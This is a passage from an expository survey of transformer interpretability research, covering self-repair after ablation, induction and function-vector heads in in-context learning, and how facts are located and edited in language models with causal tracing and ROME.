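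A toy model in the same paper shows why these two effects look the same under ablation. One component adds x to the output, and a later component responds to it. Under "erasure", the later component always adds −x, so the output is zero whatever the value of x. Under "self-repair" in the strict sense, the later component adds nothing while x has its normal value and supplies the missing amount when x changes. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although the later component replaces the lost x only under self-repair.

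Copy suppression, which Callum McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, resembles erasure. They concluded that head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, suppresses whatever token the network is predicting. With the name movers gone, the network predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress and lowers the logit of "Mary" by less. Head 10.7 therefore appears more helpful after the ablation, although its function has not changed. Rushing and Nanda think this partly explains the backup behaviour. The copy suppression account corrects the description of head 10.7 without changing its place in the circuit.

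Those studies used narrow tasks, whereas Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using up to a million tokens per model in several model families. On average, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

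One cause turned out to be the normalisation step before the final logits. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation, which divides the stream by its overall scale, then amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, a head with nothing but normalisation after it changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

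Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide because the ratio is hard to measure.

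They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of a layer's repair, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

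The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in some ordinary text when nothing is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads started copying names too. "Backup" therefore describes only what they do on one set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the earliest one to do it may signal that the job is finished. They call this speculative and note that induction heads do not seem to be repaired. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

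### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that appear to compensate for an ablated component respond to its signal all the time, in proportion to the signal's strength. On this account, their response changes after ablation because the signal has changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In each prompt, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. The score is the verdict margin, the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for 53–57% of the network's total effect on the verdict.

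The dose measures how strongly the core distinguishes the two statements. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The neuron has its normal activation at λ = 1, the partner statement's activation at λ = −1, and the midpoint between the two at λ = 0.

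Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0 on both. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, pushing the activation past its value for the false one. On the false statement, where Δ has the opposite sign, zero ablation gives a dose of +2 and exaggerates the normal signal. An experimenter who zeroed the neuron to remove its information would instead make both activations look more typical of falsehood.

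Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but a large dose for any pair whose activations are close together, because Δ is in the denominator. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 if the replacement comes from a prompt with the same verdict and near −1 if the verdict is the opposite. Random doses of this kind might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on paired prompts, not ordinary text.

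To measure how a later component responds, they nest two interventions. They set the core to a chosen dose and let the later layers respond. In this altered network, they then replace the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the partner's core at the same dose. The component's contribution, E, is the verdict margin before this replacement minus the margin after it. E is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Both margins come from the altered network, so the damage from changing the core cancels out. Unlike the direct effect, E also includes the component's effects through later layers.

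The proposed law is a straight line for each component r:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The first term, own, is the component's contribution when the core favours neither verdict. The slope γ is how much the component's contribution changes per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

In an invented example, the core contributes 2λ to the margin, and a later component has own = −0.2 and γ = −0.6. We ignore the rest of the network and assume the two contributions add.

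| Dose | Core | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | +2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −2.0 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

Removing the core's signal takes away 2.0, but the sum falls by only 1.4, so the later component appears to have repaired 0.6 of the damage. At a dose of −1, which reverses the core's signal, the later component even supports the correct verdict, because the core now pushes towards the wrong one. The later component opposes the core in every case. A neuron in Gemma-2 behaves much like this. Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, goes from −2.1 in the normal network to +1.1 when the core's signal is reversed.

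### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test from the models' weights alone, before running any doses. They looked for directions, mostly single neurons, whose output strongly raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth or falsehood. The core could influence 81 of these. Of those 81, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

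The figure of 68 shows that most of the chosen components respond to the core, but not whether they respond linearly. To check this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve through the same points would predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve had about one sixth of the line's squared error, so the response does bend. The bend is small, since adding a quadratic term typically changed the slope by 0.6–2.5%.

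The law also holds only over a limited range. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines. Real ablations often fall outside that range. Mean-ablating name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small does so on 40% of prompt pairs. The set of components was picked for its truth-related vocabulary, so it cannot show how common counterweights are in the network as a whole. All four large models also did only a single task with a one-word answer.

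The test on GPT-2 small is a useful check because other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each prompt with a copy in which the two names were swapped. Ten of the heads they studied were in later layers, where the core could affect them, and seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. Copy suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest, which agrees with the earlier account of what the head does.

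Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to 11.10 reading the core mainly through head 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, and the share of variance a straight line explained rose from 41% to 97%. The count of seven depends on how the second replacement is computed. When they computed it as in the four-model experiment, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted the held-out doses less accurately.

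Normalisation is the main reason not to treat this as the only explanation. In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweights. But their intervention replaces the core's signal, whereas deletion removes it and tends to shrink the residual stream. They note that the check does not carry over to deletion, so Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% stands. A slope also does not show what produces a response, since copy suppression and a neuron that cancels an earlier head could both give a negative slope by different means.

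### Searching for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe the same heads as dormant backups that become active when the name movers are removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers already removed. A head's score is the size of its effect on the output in the second case minus the size in the first. Only heads that matter more once the name movers are gone get a high score, so irrelevant heads and heads that have a large effect both times score low.

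The method ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 small, eight of which were known backups. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output gave an average of about 0.40.

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates how well hidden the backups are in the intact network, because only conditional co-ablation starts from the known name movers. Gong and colleagues also used that knowledge without ablating anything, ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output followed that of the name movers, and scored 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96. The top of the list is also less impressive than the overall score, since only four of the eight known backups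 were among the first eight heads.

In a further experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is better evidence that the change in the backups restores part of the behaviour. With the normalisation scale fixed, the backups kept about 81% of their increase in effect, so normalisation does not explain most of the increase.

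### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A component can contribute almost nothing in the normal network and still follow the straight-line law if its two terms cancel at λ = 1. One Mistral neuron has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its fitted contribution is 0.002 in the normal network and 0.095 when the core's signal is removed. It looks like a dormant backup under Gong and colleagues' definition and is a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition.

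The mathematical example that Gong and colleagues use to define a perfectly dormant backup has the same property. The main components supply a signal q, which is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are removed, and the backup supplies 1 − q. The backup's output therefore changes linearly with q, from 0 in the intact network to one half when q is halved. "Counterweight" is a misleading name for such a component, because the main components' signal suppresses it and it never opposes the right answer.

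Gong and colleagues' own measurements also suggest a gradual response. They reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured how much the logit difference fell when they ablated a backup head as well. The average drop grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and they could look just as smooth if individual heads switched on abruptly at different points.

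The two papers disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues consider it a clear case of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' reported fits, its slope is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of intervention may explain the difference. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers copy, while zero ablation also removes whatever their outputs have in common for both names. Head 10.6 might respond mainly to that shared part. The disagreement may also come from the measurement, since the slope became reliable under the other way of computing the replacement. Ahmad and colleagues controlled only two of the three name movers, but this cannot explain the disagreement, because the third is in the same layer as head 10.6 and cannot affect its input.

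A component that does not respond to small changes in the main signal and switches on only after a large loss would separate the accounts. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a component would count against their general claim, and their results do not rule one out. To look for one, an experimenter could weaken the name movers in small steps, both by scaling their output towards zero and by exchanging the names, while holding normalisation and head 10.7 fixed. The most informative doses would be just below normal strength, because Ahmad and colleagues tested none between 1 and ½. The experimenter would also need to plot each backup head's response on individual prompts. A steady change from the first small step would support the dose account, while a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise would show that the head is a dormant spare.

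## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

The circuit for indirect objects includes four induction heads, a kind of attention head that researchers had already found in other transformers. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the logit of "B". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads also account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt to predict what comes next. This includes few-shot learning, where the model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt.

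The narrow claim, that certain heads copy repeated patterns, needs much less evidence than the broad claim that they are behind most in-context learning.

### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text contains the name "Ostrava", which the model splits into the tokens "Ost" and "rava", and "Ost" appears again later. The model completes the name using a previous token head and, in a later layer, an induction head, both of which also appear in the indirect object circuit. At the first "rava", the previous token head records that the preceding token was "Ost". At the second "Ost", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to the first "rava" and copies it by raising its logit.

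A single ordinary layer cannot do this because, without the previous-token head, the vector at "rava" contains no information about the token before it.

The same rule works for any A and B, including random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads in larger models by giving each model a repeated sequence of random tokens. They looked for heads that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. As *some common confusion about induction heads* points out, the term now has two definitions, one based on the mechanism in toy models and one based on behaviour in larger models. A head can pass the behavioural test without using the toy-model mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Ost", and the induction head then attends to the next position.

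The narrow claim is well supported under the behavioural definition. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) found that when "A" has had several different continuations, some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B favour the latest and others the first, while a few also depend on the tokens before "A".

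### The evidence for the broad claim

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. They studied 34 transformers and ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times.

Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from ablations. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had fully connected layers, ablation showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that they account for most of it only suggestive. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

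"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a change to the architecture that lets each key mix information from the current token and the one before it, so that a single layer can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they normally lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce this in-context learning, but larger models could still have other ways of achieving it.

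For large models, the case that induction heads help models learn from the prompt rested mainly on timing. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the fall in loss from the 50th to the 500th token in a text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A fall of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve showed a bump. But Olsson and colleagues noted that other heads that work together across layers might form at the same time and account for much of the improvement.

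Olsson and colleagues found that one head in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the copying test also attended to matching words across English, French and German. Another, given lines that each followed one of four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. They therefore suggested that the heads that copy also perform a looser kind of induction, in which the earlier "A" and "B" only need to resemble the current ones. They described their overall evidence as strong in small attention-only models and correlational in large ones.

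### Testing the mechanism by causal scrubbing

The textbook mechanism turned out to be incomplete even in a two-layer model. Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested it with causal scrubbing, a systematic form of resample ablation they introduced in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about a network implies that many of its activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head's output is irrelevant, replacing it with the head's output on any other text should not hurt performance. If a component only detects whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should work as well as its activation on another. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

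*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. Two of the 16 heads were induction heads. On text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this 0.053 gap that remains closed after the swaps.

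Under the first hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at the position in question, and their keys depend only on what the previous token head copied there. It recovered 35% of the gap. Testing the parts separately gave 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries, so the account of the queries was the least accurate. The researchers then revised the hypothesis in steps:

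| Change to the hypothesis | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 35% |
| Include the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Treat three first-layer heads as if they always attend to the current token | 86% |
| Allow for exceptions in the previous token head, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

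A different version recovered 91% by leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed, but it made fewer claims about what those heads do. A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation, since a vaguer hypothesis permits fewer swaps. One of the method's developers later wrote, in a comment on Redwood Research's post, that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means. The separate tests are easier to interpret. They support the basic route from the previous token head to the induction head's keys and show that the queries need more than the current token. This refines the account of how the heads work without contradicting the claim that they copy patterns.

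### Function-vector heads

Eric Todd's and Roee Hendel's teams had separately found another mechanism for few-shot learning. Certain heads produce a "function vector" that represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

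The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove heads that matter for a different reason.

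To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated induction heads except those that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head had similar effects. Without the control, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which probably explains why induction heads seemed so important in earlier ablation studies.

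The result was different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. The two measures can give different results because this one depends only on the difference in loss between two positions in a text. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both tokens, the model is much worse but its score is unchanged.

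*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in new 3-billion-parameter models tested in the same way. In the conventionally trained model, removing 9% of heads hurt predictions of later tokens more when they were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads. But most of the damage from removing function-vector heads was already present early in the text, so removing induction heads changed the score more.

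The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, though on different tasks from those in the test. They chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. The ablations show which heads few-shot learning depends on, but not how those heads identify the task. Other heads may also have compensated for the ablated induction heads.

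### Does few-shot learning grow out of induction?

Induction heads might still matter during training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that the changing heads might perform both functions throughout, but thought this fitted poorly with their finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores were important.

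Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link between induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt. They trained two models with a billion parameters each. For one, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps.

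The altered model could still largely learn from a few examples. On 34 tasks that require something other than copying, such as naming a capital, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's success came from copying answers that happened to appear in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The altered model also developed function-vector heads. Its score on the measure from 2022 got worse during training even as it learned these tasks, so a sudden improvement on that measure is poor evidence that few-shot learning has emerged.

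The altered model still had some induction, and both models did badly on several tasks. The main results come from one training run per method. These results count against the idea that few-shot learning needs many strong induction heads to appear abruptly, but weaker induction could still help.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Even so, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did more harm than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. Some of those induction heads may also have been function-vector heads, and the comparison with random heads cannot rule this out.

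Kapl and colleagues did control for the overlap, and found that the importance of induction heads depends on how a model is built. They tested a conventional model, models grown during training by duplicating layers, and models that run the same layers repeatedly. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance dropped more in the grown and repeated-layer models than in the conventional one. In all three types, removing function-vector heads still did more harm than removing induction heads.

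### Inducing a function instead of a token

Induction can also operate on something more abstract than tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the expected answer is 7. Because 7 does not appear in the examples, the model cannot copy it and has to infer that it should add one to the usual sum.

Ye and colleagues used path patching in Google's Gemma-2 9B and found three groups of heads. At each example's answer, previous token heads attend to the "=" just before it, where the model has already prepared the ordinary sum. They think these heads record the mismatch between that sum and the answer given. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the example answers and supply the "+1". Consolidation heads in the last two layers then appear to combine the information. The first two groups are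 arranged like an ordinary induction circuit, but they pass on an operation instead of a token.

With 16 examples, the model answered 86% of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Each function induction head supplies part of the operation. One promotes the number that is one more than the sum, while another promotes all larger digits. Removing the same six heads also reduced accuracy when the model had to shift multiple-choice answers by one letter, encode letters with a simple cipher, or add in base 8. The model kept some ability on the first two tasks, so other components must contribute. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit does not fully meet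 the tests of faithfulness and completeness.

In Llama 2, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31 and Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads are all before layer 20, so the two sets do not overlap, although both carry information about the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) connects function vectors more directly to an abstract form of induction. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector for the pattern ABA to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Ablating seven "symbolic induction" heads, which work with the pattern instead of particular tokens, reduced this to 65%. For the pattern ABB, the same ablation left accuracy unchanged at 89%. The function vector can evidently replace those heads' output fully for ABB and partly for ABA, as expected if it carries the result of their computation.

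These findings support the broad claim only if "induction head" means any head that looks back at earlier examples and applies what it finds. Olsson and colleagues included looser kinds of matching in their definition, but they expected the same heads that copy random sequences to do this matching too. The controlled ablations are evidence against that for few-shot learning in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The broad claim therefore has to be narrowed to small attention-only models and to the part of in-context learning that comes from repeated text. The narrow claim has only been refined, with a fuller account of how the heads find the token to copy.

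## Where language models store facts

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so an induction head has nothing to copy, and the answer has to come from the network's weights. In 2021 and 2022, two research groups proposed that such answers come from small, identifiable parts of the fully connected layers. As evidence, both groups showed that changing those parts changed the answer.

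The evidence bears on three claims. The first, about location, is that the activations at a certain layer and text position carry enough information to produce the answer. The second, about storage, is that certain weights supply that information. The third, about editability, is that changing certain weights changes the answer. Researchers have often used successful edits as evidence about storage, and much of the later work examines whether this inference is valid.

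### Knowledge neurons

Both proposals build on a view of fully connected layers that Mor Geva and colleagues put forward in 2020. In this view, each neuron responds to some pattern in its input, its "key", and adds a fixed vector, its "value", to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) For example, a neuron might respond to text about Ireland's capital and add a vector that raises the score of "Dublin".

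Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, claimed that a few such neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They scored each neuron at the position of the blank by

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with that activation. Integrating P′ gives the total change in probability, so the score equals the probability lost when that neuron alone drops to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, then kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the same fact.

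This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The procedure partly determined this number, because the researchers adjusted the second cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The drop in probability is largely expected, because the method picks neurons whose removal lowers it. Web text provided a more independent test. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences chosen only for containing the subject.

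A 29% drop would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so most of the model's confidence usually remains without these neurons. Self-repair may hide some of their importance, but the result would also be expected if many other neurons contribute. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30% of each set, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore represent a relation such as "capital of".

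Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that the methods for editing facts also work on some grammatical patterns. They concluded that the thesis is an oversimplification at best, and that the patterns in these weights do not amount to knowledge. Their result weakens the argument that a successful edit shows where a model keeps a dedicated store of facts. It is compatible with a broader version of the thesis, in which fully connected layers hold many kinds of associations, including which word forms go together.

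### Causal tracing

Knowledge neurons are mostly in BERT's top layers, at the position where the model fills in the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, pointed to a different place in a different kind of model. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts the next token, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It requires three runs of the network:

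1. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the network the prompt about the Space Needle and saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The noise is three times as large as the typical variation between token vectors, so the network can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
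3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites one activation, at one layer and text position, with its value from the clean run.

The measured effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter repeats the third run for every layer and position to map the effect.

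Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream had a large effect at the last token of the prompt in late layers, where the network is about to give its answer. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name in middle layers, where restoring layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues had expected the effect at the end of the prompt, but the effect at the subject's name was a new finding.

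They then restored the outputs of one kind of component at a time. At the last subject token, restoring fully connected layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention layers recovered 1.6. Researchers usually restore a block of neighbouring layers, often five or ten, so the test identifies a region rather than a single layer.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers are needed to produce the answer. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but froze the fully connected layers there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Early activations therefore depend on the middle fully connected layers to produce the answer, while later activations do not.

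From this they inferred that the middle fully connected layers receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* traced recall in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and found a similar pattern of an early and a late site.

Tracing supports the location claim more directly than the storage claim. The noise hides which building the prompt is about, so restoring an activation that only identifies the Space Needle would also bring back "Seattle", even if the network looked up the city later. The freezing experiment makes this less likely for the middle layers but doesn't rule it out. Those layers might be combining "Space" and "Needle" into a single landmark, which later components connect with a city.

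### Editing a fact with ROME

To test the storage claim, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts in the layers they had identified. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W, the second matrix of one fully connected layer. ROME treats W as a memory that maps a key k, the vector of neuron activations, to a value Wk, the layer's output. Changing the Space Needle's city to Paris takes three steps.

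The researchers first compute the subject's key, k\*. They run the network on 50 short random texts followed by "Space Needle" and average the layer's neuron activations at the last token. Next they search for a value v\* that makes the network predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the completion of "Space Needle is a", so that the network still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. They then replace W with

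Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the subject's key now produces the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. If k has little in common with k\*, this ratio is near zero and the output barely changes.

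Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on essentially all the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. The true answer remained more probable on 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by further training on the new statement, matched ROME on the original prompts but lowered the share for similar subjects to 40.4%.

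Editing knowledge neurons worked poorly in GPT-2 XL. The new answer was more probable than the original on 28.7% of prompts, compared with 22.2% without an edit. Dai and colleagues developed the method for BERT, so its failure to carry over to GPT-2 XL does not contradict their original measurements.

ROME's edits also affected the model's open-ended writing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around the 18th layer, within the region that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that those layers store facts.

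ROME's edits work in only one direction, however. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is in" does not change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit. Niu and colleagues argued that tests of a factual edit should include such reversals and synonym substitutions, because someone who knew the new fact would handle both. Failure on a reversal limits what we can claim ROME inserts, but it is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored, since a model might store the two directions separately.

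### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues averaged their tracing and editing results over many facts before comparing them. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the results separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

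They edited every fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the target answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.98 scores about 0.98. For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the share of the true answer's probability that tracing recovered at that layer.

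If editing works best where the model stores a fact, and tracing finds that place, rewrite scores should rise with tracing effects. The correlation between them was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the near-uniform success is itself surprising. Causal tracing suggested that many facts lay outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits within layers 4–9 still changed them. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on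 paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, or located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

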